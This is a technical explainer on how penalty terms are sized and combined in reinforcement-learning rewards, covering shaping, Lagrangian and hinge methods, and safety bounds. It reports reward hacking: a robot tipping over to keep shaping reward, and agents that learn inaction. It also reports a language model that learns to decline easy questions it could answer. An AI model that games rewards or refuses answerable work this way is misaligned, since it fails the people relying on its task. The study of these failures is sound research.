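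When a violation cuts a step's total reward by a percentage, the effect depends on whether that total is positive or negative. Suppose a step earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of 0.4. A 25% cut lowers the total from 0.6 to 0.45, a smaller loss than the agent would take without the penalty. If the penalty is 1.4, the same cut raises the total from −0.4 to −0.3, so the agent gains reward even if the violation does nothing for the task.

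Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by replacing each penalty with a bounded reward, exp(−ψ/μ), where ψ is the penalised quantity and μ sets the scale. For power use, the reward is 1 when the robot uses none and falls towards 0 as it uses more. Every term is then positive, so violations reduce the total but can't make it negative. However, the reward flattens when ψ is large. Once ψ is three times μ, the reward has fallen to 0.05, and further violations barely change it. An idle robot also gets the full reward for saving power, so the task reward must still be large enough that working earns more than staying idle.

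The argument about shrinking penalties is a derivation, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison. Their robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, also worked only in simulation. It kept doing its task under its limits, reaching target positions to within 3.2 cm on average on easy terrain. It exceeded its mild speed limit 11.6% of the time, partly because the limit conflicted with the task. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, and at the limit of 0.25 metres per second the robot could travel exactly 2.5 metres in a ten-second episode.

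### Shaping terms that cancel out

Some added rewards and penalties can never cause an agent to give up its task, however large they are. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these terms is

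[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Multiplying all the potentials by 1,000 changes that amount but not the ranking of policies. In an endless task, the first term vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

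Suppose the designer gives lawns a potential of −5 and everywhere else 0, with no discounting. The robot loses 5 points when it steps onto a lawn and gets them back when it steps off. These terms can speed up or slow down learning, but they cannot make the best policy avoid lawns. A penalty meant to change the best policy must therefore take a form not based on a potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any added reward not based on a potential can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward design to such rewards.

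The condition on final states matters most when an agent can end an episode early. Suppose the potential rises to 8 as the robot nears the customer's door. If the final state keeps its potential, the robot can tip over at the door and keep the 8 points without delivering anything. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that giving every final state a potential of zero prevents this, because the last step then subtracts whatever the robot has gained.

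The remedy can slow learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that when only reaching the goal earns reward, all episodes that miss it have the same return under the remedy, however close they came. Its method gives up the guarantee of an unchanged optimum to speed up learning. The guarantee also assumes that the potentials stay fixed, but Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that in current systems the information that guides the learner often changes during training.

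In group-relative training, potential-based terms can cancel out. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so if the algorithm scores each attempt by its undiscounted total, the terms add the same constant to every score in the group. These terms are safe, but they cannot help the learner tell one failed attempt from another.

### When the penalty is the only signal

Penalties that do not cancel can supply a signal when the task reward gives none. Early in training on a hard task, every attempt in a group may fail. The task rewards are then identical, all group-relative advantages are zero, and the policy does not change. Li and Shi, whose *RLVP* experiments penalised destructive commands, analyse the case with a standard formula for variance. Let O be the outcome reward, P a score for how the agent behaved along the way, and w the weight on that score. Within a group of attempts,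 the variance of the total reward is

Var(O + wP) = Var(O) + w²·Var(P) + 2w·Cov(O, P)

When all attempts fail or all succeed, only the middle term is left. A penalty usually adds some variance, because only some attempts include the bad action.

The same property leads to the inaction trap. Suppose a model fails a task in all four attempts, committing three, two and one violations in the first three and doing nothing in the fourth. With a penalty of 1 per violation, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training most strongly reinforces doing nothing.

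Li and Shi tested this case on mathematical theorems, using a program that checks each step of a proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a penalty for every step the program rejected and no reward for completing a proof. Success fell to nearly zero in all three training runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Success did not collapse in any run under three reward schemes without penalties. When they added a credit for progress to the penalty, success collapsed in two runs and reached 100% in the third. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a mixture fails.

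The last term of the formula matters when breaking a rule helps the agent succeed. Suppose two attempts earn 1 point by breaking a rule that carries a penalty of 1, and two others follow the rule and fail. All four totals are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Li and Shi avoid this cancellation by normalising outcome rewards and path penalties separately before combining them. They also apply each penalty only to the words or commands that made up the offending action, so training can reinforce the rest of a successful attempt. In a related test with credits and penalties for steps in a chain of file operations, combining everything into one total doubled the number of episodes the model needed to reach a set level of success.

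If an algorithm normalises the penalties and the task reward separately, and divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does, only the penalties' sizes relative to one another matter. The balance between penalties and task then depends on how the algorithm combines the two normalised scores.

This approach produced the sharp drop in violations in the command-line experiment, but success there was too rare for the test to reveal a loss of ability. Simpler administration and customer-service tasks give better evidence, since the models solved most of them. On these tasks, models trained on outcomes alone broke rules in nearly every episode. With the combined approach, almost all episodes were free of violations, success stayed high and the number of actions stayed about the same. The models had only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and Shi built the tasks themselves.

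### Giving up with a task reward in place

Penalties can make an agent stop doing its task even when success is rewarded. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a scoring rule that several researchers recommend for discouraging made-up answers. The rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An ideal agent answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

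In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

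Penalties on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones, because it uses shared parameters to decide whether to answer. Once the model rarely answers, training does little to reverse this. The training signal on the decision is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The pull of the KL term back towards the reference policy shrinks by the same factor. The KL penalty for never answering is also small. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, the penalty is about 2.1 nats, or 0.02 points when β is 0.01.

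The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. It can also be temporary. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed by step 10, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the easy questions. Che and colleagues designed their question mixtures to meet the conditions for collapse, so the result shows that collapse is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

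Making the penalty smaller may not help if the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When only one of 16 attempts answers, its advantage is about +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ, so every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with rewards for both correctness and accurate confidence. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only after deployment. In the smaller model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions answered from 47% to around 80%.

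Penalties can also cause inaction when they have little to do with success. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model as an airline's customer-service agent, where success depends on making the change that the customer wants and the airline permits. Generic rules, such as confirming before taking an action, made the model stop taking risky actions within a few rounds of training. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect, but on average no set of rules beat training on the outcome alone. The training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 rounds with rules about which changes the airline forbids, and from 0.09 to 0.50 without them.

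### Four rules for adding penalties

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments. Designers should penalise specific actions that a program can recognise as bad, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. A reward for the outcome should remain the agent's main reason to act. The theorem-proving collapse supports this rule most directly, but the trivia experiment shows that following it may not be enough.

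The third rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative, so that the agent learns what to do as well as what to avoid. Without these credits and a few demonstrations of compliance, training did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules. The full method includes all of these parts, so its good results are not evidence that small penalties work alone.

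The agent must sometimes perform the compliant action during training, because rewards can't reinforce an action it never tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file; otherwise the change silently failed. No method that relied only on rewards succeeded, but adding a single demonstration led to perfect success on new examples.

The agent must also be unable to game whatever triggers the penalty, which argues against letting a model judge when to apply it. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a judge made from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model as the agent. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its alarms were false. Agents trained with the rule committed 0.38 violations per episode and succeeded 33% of the time, with large differences among the three runs. Agents trained with the judge committed 0.94 violations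 per episode and never succeeded.

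## How large should a single penalty be?

A penalty that is too small leaves the bad behaviour in place, and one that is too large can stop the agent from doing its task. The right size depends on whether the behaviour must never happen or only needs to stay under a limit. The penalty for driving into a pedestrian, for example, should be large enough to rule it out. The penalty for crossing lawns only needs to keep it under the limit, and a larger one makes the agent worse at its task.

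### The smallest penalty that rules out accidents

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a penalty large enough that the best policy never causes an accident. This is difficult because an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car going too fast and too close to a pedestrian will hit them even if it brakes at once. The proof assumes that an accident happens within H steps of becoming unavoidable, and that every action has a predictable result.

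After an accident, the agent loses C points at every later step, forever. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an agent that makes an accident unavoidable can collect at most r_max for H steps before the losses begin. Its return is at most

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that acts safely can stay safe from then on, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always the better one if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which requires

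C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, C must be more than about 0.106 points per step. The agent receives this penalty at every step forever, so the discounted total is C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6 points. A designer who instead ends the episode at the accident must make the single penalty larger than that total. If an unavoidable accident can take 100 steps to arrive (H = 100), the single penalty must be more than about 173 points, because the agent can collect more reward before the accident and the later penalty is discounted more.

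A designer who adds small penalties for other behaviours may also have to raise the lump sum. Suppose the small penalties can total 0.5 points per step, so that the worst ordinary reward is now −0.5 and the best is still 1. With H = 10, the required lump sum rises from 10.6 to about 66. The extra penalties lower the return of a long, safe episode relative to a quick accident, for the same reason that the delivery robot did better by tipping over.

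The formula compares the best possible unsafe outcome with the worst possible safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough. Thomas and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to run without falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with their heads. The algorithm calculated C from the rewards seen so far and used a learned model of the robot's movements to look ten steps ahead. It matched or beat the returns of several other safe-learning methods with a fraction of the accidents, though looking ahead accounts for some of the improvement. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer accidents but slower learning.

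Chance makes the required penalty larger. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks in which every episode ends in either a safe state or an unsafe one, and look for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are, as long as they stay within a known range. Their answer is

penalty = (r_max − r_min) · D / K

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. D is the longest an episode can be expected to last. K, which they call controllability, is roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. It is 1 when actions have certain results and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

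Choosing the safer policy can lose at most (r_max − r_min) · D points on the task. If it lowers the probability of an accident by K, the penalty must be more than that loss divided by K. When rewards vary by 1 point per step and episodes last up to 100 steps, a penalty of 100 is enough in a fully predictable world. If the safer choice lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points, the penalty has to be 500. A particular task may need a far smaller penalty, or none if the safest route is also the shortest.

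In the researchers' smallest example, an agent loses 1 point per step and can leave through an unsafe exit one step away or a safe exit two steps away. It takes the unsafe exit unless the penalty there is more than 2 points. If the last step to the safe exit often fails, the agent loses another point on each attempt, so the penalty must be larger to match.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues then trained an agent to cross a small grid containing lava, with random moves replacing a quarter of the agent's own. They tried penalties from 0 to 5. With small penalties the agent kept ending up in the lava, and with large ones it took longer to learn. They also had the agent estimate the penalty during training, updating it from the gap between the highest and lowest returns it had predicted. This estimate gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly.

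The same estimate worked in a harder simulation, in which a robot drives to a series of goals and any collision ends the episode. The robot collided far less often than robots trained with three standard methods, two of which were designed to enforce a cost limit of zero. It also collected less reward, partly because it kept well away from hazards, while the reward was given for moving towards the goal. The theory covers only accidents that end an episode, and it treats them all as equally bad.

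### The accident rate that a penalty accepts

When no policy is perfectly safe, any finite penalty implies an accident rate that the designer is willing to accept. Suppose a driverless car earns 10 points for completing a trip, loses 1,000 for a crash and scores 0 if it stays parked. If it crashes on a fraction p of its trips, driving is better than parking as long as

10(1 − p) − 1,000p > 0

This holds whenever p is below 10/1,010, or just under 1%. A policy that crashes once in 150 trips therefore scores higher than leaving the car in the garage, even though the penalty is a hundred times the reward for a trip. The designer would need a penalty of about 10 million points to make driving worthwhile only when crashes are rarer than one per million trips.

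The size of the penalty also determines how much extra crash risk the car will accept to drive faster. If driving faster earns an extra 0.5 points per trip, it raises the car's expected reward as long as it adds less than about one crash per 2,000 trips. Before any training, designers can calculate the accident rate at which two policies earn the same expected reward, then ask whether people would accept that rate.

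Raising the penalty until the implied rate is acceptable makes learning harder. A beginner that crashes on 20% of its trips averages −192 points with the 1,000-point penalty and about −2 million with a 10-million-point penalty. It scores better by staying parked, so it may never practise enough to become safe.

Very rare accidents also give the learner few examples. A policy that crashes ten times per million trips is ten times worse than the designer's standard, but about 90% of batches of 10,000 trips would contain no crash. In the other batches, a single penalty of 10 million points would outweigh everything else the car had learned from.

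### Penalties that start at a limit

If some amount of the behaviour is acceptable, the designer can penalise only the excess. The delivery robot from the first example crosses 16 lawns a day, and it makes x²/2 fewer deliveries if it avoids x of those crossings. Suppose the designer wants at most 13 crossings. With an ordinary penalty of λ points per crossing, the robot avoids λ crossings, so the right value of λ is exactly 3. If λ is 6, the robot avoids six crossings and loses 18 deliveries a day instead of 4.5.

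A hinge penalty is zero below the limit and rises in a straight line above it:

κ · max(0, C − d)

where C is the average cost, d the limit and κ the coefficient. With κ = 2, the robot makes 14 crossings. With κ = 3 it makes 13, and with κ = 6 or κ = 600 it still makes 13, because avoiding another crossing would lose deliveries and save nothing. This is an exact penalty: a finite coefficient gives the same best policy as the limit itself, and anything above the minimum makes no difference.

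*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method, P3O, on this idea. The paper proves that the hinge penalty is exact if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. The multiplier is the return the agent would gain if the designer loosened the limit by one unit, which for the robot is 3 deliveries per crossing. No policy can gain more than the multiplier for each unit by which it breaks the limit, so if κ is larger, breaking the limit always loses more than it gains. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum is also the best policy when the multiplier is used as an ordinary penalty, which may not hold for the limited set of policies a neural network can represent.

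With a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2) · max(0, C − d)², the robot never quite gets its crossings down to the limit. It avoids 3ρ/(1 + ρ) crossings, which is 1.5 when ρ is 1, 2.73 when it is 10 and 2.97 when it is 100. The penalty curve starts flat, so the last fraction of a crossing above the limit adds almost no penalty, while avoiding it still loses deliveries at a rate of 3 per crossing. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives the general rule that smooth penalties such as the quadratic usually need an infinitely large coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly.

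In theory, then, a designer could give a hinge penalty an enormous coefficient without worrying about its exact size, but in practice training has to estimate the average number of crossings from a limited number of episodes. If the robot's true average is exactly 13 crossings, about half the batches will average slightly more than 13 and half slightly less. The penalty pushes the policy towards fewer crossings with strength κ in the batches above 13 and has no effect in those below. These pushes are about as strong as the pull of the delivery reward when κ is 4, but they overwhelm it when κ is 400.

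Zhang and colleagues identify another source of error in P3O, which evaluates each new policy using situations the previous policy encountered. The worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies, so a larger κ calls for smaller steps. Their results were still stable over a wide range of κ. When a four-legged robot had to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone, P3O earned a return of 254 with a cost of 46, under the limit of 50. A standard Lagrangian method was more cautious, with a return of 190 and a cost of 28.

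Belouadah and colleagues are more critical of penalty methods, arguing that the large coefficients these methods often need amplify training noise and make policies too cautious. One of the 12 algorithms they compare, EPO, increases its penalty coefficient during training. With a cost limit of 25, it finished at 13.9 on a running task with a four-legged robot and 13.1 on one with a humanoid. A standard Lagrangian method finished just under the limit on the first task and slightly over it on the second, with returns 14% and 12% higher than EPO's. The two methods differ in other ways, so the rising coefficient may not explain the whole gap.

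### Letting training find the coefficient

The Lagrangian method avoids choosing a coefficient in advance. The designer sets the limit d, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost C.
2. Improve the policy on the return minus λ times the cost.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. With several limits, each has its own multiplier.

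In the delivery robot example, the limit is 13 crossings, η is 0.5, and the multiplier starts at zero. For simplicity, we assume the robot adapts fully to each new multiplier before the next update.

| Round | Multiplier | Crossings per day | Crossings over the limit | Deliveries lost per day | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.25 |
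| 3 | 2.25 | 13.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.625 |

The excess halves in every round, and the multiplier approaches 3, the coefficient the designer would have needed to know in advance. A larger step is not always faster. With η = 1.5, the multiplier goes from 0 to 4.5, then to 2.25 and 3.375, overshooting 3 on alternate rounds. With η = 2, it jumps between 0 and 6 indefinitely, and the robot alternates between 16 crossings and 10.

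Real policies adapt gradually, which makes overshooting more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in control engineering terms in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it responds late. If the excess is 3, 2, 1 and then 0 over four rounds, and η is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 3. It peaks just as the violation disappears and starts to fall only after the cost drops below the limit. Meanwhile, the agent may be far more cautious than necessary.

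A common variant borrows the PID controller that engineers use to regulate temperatures and speeds:

λ = max(0, K_P · current excess + K_I · total past excess + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The middle term is the original rule. The first term responds immediately to the current violation and disappears with it, and the third responds when the cost is rising. With K_P and K_I both at 0.5 and K_D at zero, the same four violations give multipliers of 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 3. The penalty is strong from the first round and has started to fall by the time the violation ends. The designer must now tune three settings, and values that work for one task often fail on another.

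Newer methods are designed to reduce this tuning. ADRC estimates the disturbances that make the cost fluctuate and corrects for them. It also starts with a limit near the agent's current cost and tightens it smoothly. It reduced the frequency of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. CSPO keeps the standard multiplier and adds a temporary extra penalty while the policy is over the limit. The extra penalty is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost, which makes overshooting less likely.

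In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the task. In a navigation task with a limit of 25, the PID method earned a return of 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the standard update and 23.8 for CSPO. When a simulated cheetah had to run under a speed limit, the PID method earned 2,798, compared with 1,841 for the standard update and 2,008 for CSPO.

### Limits that no fixed coefficient can reproduce

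Even if a designer knows the final value of the multiplier, a fixed penalty of that size may not be able to replace the limit. In the version of the delivery robot example with only two routes, the short route crosses 16 lawns a day, and the detour crosses none but loses 20 deliveries. If the limit is an average of 8 crossings a day, the best policy is to choose a route at random each morning, with equal probability. The robot then averages 8 crossings and 10 lost deliveries a day.

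No fixed penalty per crossing leads reliably to this policy. The best policy switches from the short route to the detour at 1.25 points. At exactly 1.25, both routes and every mixture of them score the same, so the reward doesn't favour the half-and-half mixture. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that ordinary reward problems always have a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas meeting a limit on an average may require some randomness.

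The Lagrangian method has the same problem. Its multiplier hovers around 1.25, and the robot switches routes each time the multiplier passes that value. The average over many rounds can come close to 8 crossings, but the policy in place when training stops may always cross lawns or never cross them. To fix this, the designer can save policies from several rounds and pick one at random each day, or keep updating the multiplier after training.

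A hinge penalty on the average cost favours the mixture. With κ = 2, the short route loses 16 points in penalties, the detour loses 20 deliveries, and the mixture loses 10 deliveries. This works because the penalty depends on the policy's average cost, which no charge on individual crossings can reproduce. If the designer applies the same hinge to each day separately, a short-route day loses 16 points and a detour day loses 20, so the robot takes the short route every day.

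A KL term also makes mixtures of routes possible, because the robot's choice of route then shifts gradually, rather than suddenly, as the penalty changes. The designer can then achieve any average between 0 and 16 with a fixed penalty, but the KL term keeps the robot closer to its reference policy than the task alone would require.

### What happens when researchers vary the coefficient

The most thorough test of fixed multipliers is in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), which covers eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot moves around a flat area, for example to reach goals or press buttons, while avoiding hazards. In the other four, robots with different bodies run as fast as they can while keeping to a speed limit.

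For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. They then set two limits per task and compared three ways of meeting each one: the fixed multiplier that suited it best in the first experiment, the standard update and the PID update. In total, this took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

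At every update, the training code rescales the push from the cost to match the push from the reward, then gives the cost a share of λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the multiplier. A multiplier of 0.1 therefore gives the cost 9% of the weight, 1 gives it half, and 10 gives it 91%. The rescaling makes multipliers comparable between tasks, but because they are not raw penalty coefficients, the results do not show how many points a designer should subtract for a collision.

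Both return and cost fell as the multiplier rose, except for short stretches on two tasks where return rose slightly. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing the results across very different runs may have caused these increases. The multiplier needed to meet a given limit varied greatly from task to task.

The return lost for each unit of cost avoided also varied within a task. In the task where the robot moves in a circle, reducing the cost had little effect on the return until the cost fell to about 20, then the return dropped steeply. In the button task, this loss per unit was roughly constant. For the one-legged hopper, it was high at costs below 25, lower between 25 and 300, and high again above 300.

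Patterns like the hopper's cause trouble for fixed multipliers. If an agent could mix policies freely, mixing a low-cost policy with a very high-cost one would do better than the policies in the middle stretch, so a perfect learner with a fixed multiplier would go to one end or the other. The runs give some sign of this. With the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 400, the hopper's cost averaged 429 with a standard deviation of 199 between runs, though noisy training could also produce such a spread.

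The table shows the results for half of the tasks. Each cell contains the average return, with the average cost in brackets. The last column gives the method with the highest return among those that met the limit on average.

| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Standard update | PID update | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | Fixed |
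| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) | PID |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) | Standard |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) | None |
| Cheetah, 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) | PID |
| Cheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) | Fixed |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) | PID |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) | Standard |

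Across all eight tasks and both limits, the standard update came first seven times, the PID update six times and the fixed multiplier twice. In the remaining case, no method met the limit. The best method for a task often changed when only the limit changed. Spoor and colleagues tried just one setting of the PID update, with no derivative term, so better tuning might have improved its results.

Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the standard update's return from 22.8 to 6.6 in the goal task but left it almost unchanged in the circle task. A designer who sets a strict limit without first checking the tradeoff between return and safety may lose most of the return for a modest gain in safety.

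Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With the ant's stricter limit, the fixed multiplier had an average return of −2,602 and a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least some runs must have gone badly wrong. The two methods that adjusted the multiplier had returns above 3,300 with little variation. With the cheetah's looser limit, the fixed multiplier's average cost was within the limit, but the standard deviation was 428, more than the limit. Because individual runs can break a limit that the average meets, Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

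### Very large multipliers after training

Another sweep reaches values a hundred times higher. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapt to new tasks from experience without changing their networks. A separate part of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action. At deployment, the agent multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ · predicted cost) and renormalises. This is the reweighting formula for penalties applied to one action at a time.

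The researchers tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. Larger multipliers lowered the return in all five. In the two running tasks and a grid world with hidden obstacles, they also made the agent exceed its cost budget less often. In the two navigation tasks, violations did not fall steadily and sometimes became more frequent as the multiplier grew. Raising the multiplier beyond a certain size could therefore reduce both task performance and safety.

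This is consistent with the theory. In a given situation, a larger multiplier can never raise the predicted cost of the next action. But a different action leads to different situations, and the agent does not predict their costs. For instance, a robot that avoids every slightly risky move could spend longer among the hazards. This result concerns penalties applied after training, using a cost estimate that covers only the next action. An agent trained with the penalty could also learn about later costs.

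The penalty size at which the damage became serious varied widely across environments. Kwon and colleagues looked for the largest multiplier up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its original return. That multiplier was 1 in the grid world, 10 in one navigation task and one running task, and 30 in the other two environments.

They used these values as upper bounds for a multiplier that starts at zero in each deployment and follows the Lagrangian rule after every episode. On average, violations were less frequent with the multiplier than without it in all five environments, although the difference in one navigation task was tiny. In the ant task, the share of episodes over budget fell from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average overspend per episode, counting episodes within budget as zero, rose from 1.56 to 2.23. The agent went over budget less often but by more on average when it did, so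 whether the penalty helped depends on if the designer cares more about the number of violations or their size.

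## What happens when more behaviours are penalised at once?

A designer with a single penalty can try several sizes and keep the best. A second penalty multiplies the number of combinations to try, and the best size for each may depend on the other, because both act on the same policy. The nearest thing to a published test of this comes from research on video-game characters, in which Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*) gave an agent one, two and then three behaviours to avoid and counted the penalty settings that worked.

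### One, two and three penalties

The agent has to reach a goal in a small arena. It earns a point for arriving and small rewards for getting closer. It must also look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. It loses a fixed number of points for each step that breaks one of these requirements. The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

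Looking at the marker barely interferes with walking to the goal. With only the marker penalty, all seven sizes met the requirement, and the agent also did the task well at sizes from 0.1 to 2. Lava interferes more with walking to the goal. With both the marker and lava penalties, only 2 of the 49 combinations of sizes met the requirements and left the agent good at its task. With the energy penalty as well, none of the 343 combinations did.

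The two successful pairs of penalties were 0.10 with 2.0, and 0.25 with 1.0. If Roy and colleagues list each pair in the same order as the reward terms, the larger penalty is on lava in both. All seven pairs of equal penalties failed, which is some evidence against dividing a penalty evenly between behaviours that obstruct the task to different degrees.

Part of the decline would occur even if the penalties did not affect one another. If two of the seven sizes work for each behaviour, whatever the other penalties are, then 29% of single penalties work, but only 8% of pairs and 2% of triples. The actual result for three penalties was worse, because both successful pairs failed when the energy penalty was added, at all seven of its sizes. Either the penalties interfere with one another, or none of the seven sizes worked for the energy requirement within the training time.

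The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of penalties. The total penalty was not fixed, and with three penalties it ranged from 0.3 to 30 times the scale of the main reward. Difficulty also rose with the number of penalties, since the first behaviour was easy. A test that began with lava might have found few good sizes even for a single penalty. The grid was coarse, with neighbouring sizes differing by a factor of about two, and each combination had only one agent, so luck could have decided individual results. The counts therefore measure the difficulty of tuning several penalties more directly than they measure distortion.

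### Five limits at once

Roy and colleagues then replaced the fixed penalties with limits and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier for each one during training. Each behaviour is scored 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise, so its limit is the maximum share of the time it can occur. The agent could look away from the marker at most 10% of the time, be off the ground at most 40%, and be in lava, above a speed limit or below a minimum energy level at most 1% each.

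Agents with only one of these limits learned the task and kept to the limit within 3 million steps, although the lava limit made the task much harder than the jumping limit did. With all five limits and 10 million steps, the agent obeyed every limit but failed the task entirely. This is the inaction trap again, even though the agent was rewarded for the task. An agent that stands still on safe ground already obeys the limits on lava, speed and jumping. To learn the task from there, it has to go through clumsier policies that break some of the limits.

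A technique that the researchers had added for stability contributed to the problem. To show why training needs it, they imposed an impossible limit, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier grew without bound, the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. Multiplier normalisation prevents this by dividing a total weight of 1 between the task and the limits:

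λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training adjusts z₁ to z_K instead of the multipliers themselves, and a₀ is a constant. The task gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K). This kept training stable in the test with the impossible limit.

The drawback is that every limit reduces the task's share of the weight. If a₀ is 0, the task's share is 12% with one limit at z = 2 and 2.6% with five such limits.

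To keep the agent from neglecting the task, a sixth limit required it to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. This limit's multiplier rises as long as the agent fails to meet it. The agent then learned to reach the goal and respect all five original limits.

Success is a sparse signal, however, because it registers only when the agent arrives. The researchers got their best results from what they call a bootstrap constraint, which also applies the success multiplier to the ordinary reward, including the part for getting closer to the goal. The weight on that reward becomes

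max(λ₀, λ_success)

If the other limits have reduced λ₀ to 2.6% but repeated failure has raised the success multiplier to 30%, the reward gets a weight of 30%. The agent improved at the task much faster with this change. The method also worked with four limits on a map about 30,000 times the size of the agent, although training took up to 50 million steps.

These runs show that an agent can satisfy several requirements without giving up its task, at least when the task can gain weight on the same terms as the requirements. They do not compare spread penalties with concentrated ones, because the training process determined how the weight was divided. In a later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) acknowledges that adjusting the multipliers lengthens training and that some behaviours do not fit a yes-or-no test, but still recommends limits as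 the default because they save repeated redesigns of the reward. The 343 runs with fixed penalties took about a billion steps in total, compared with 10 million for one run with five limits.

### Many small penalties on legged robots

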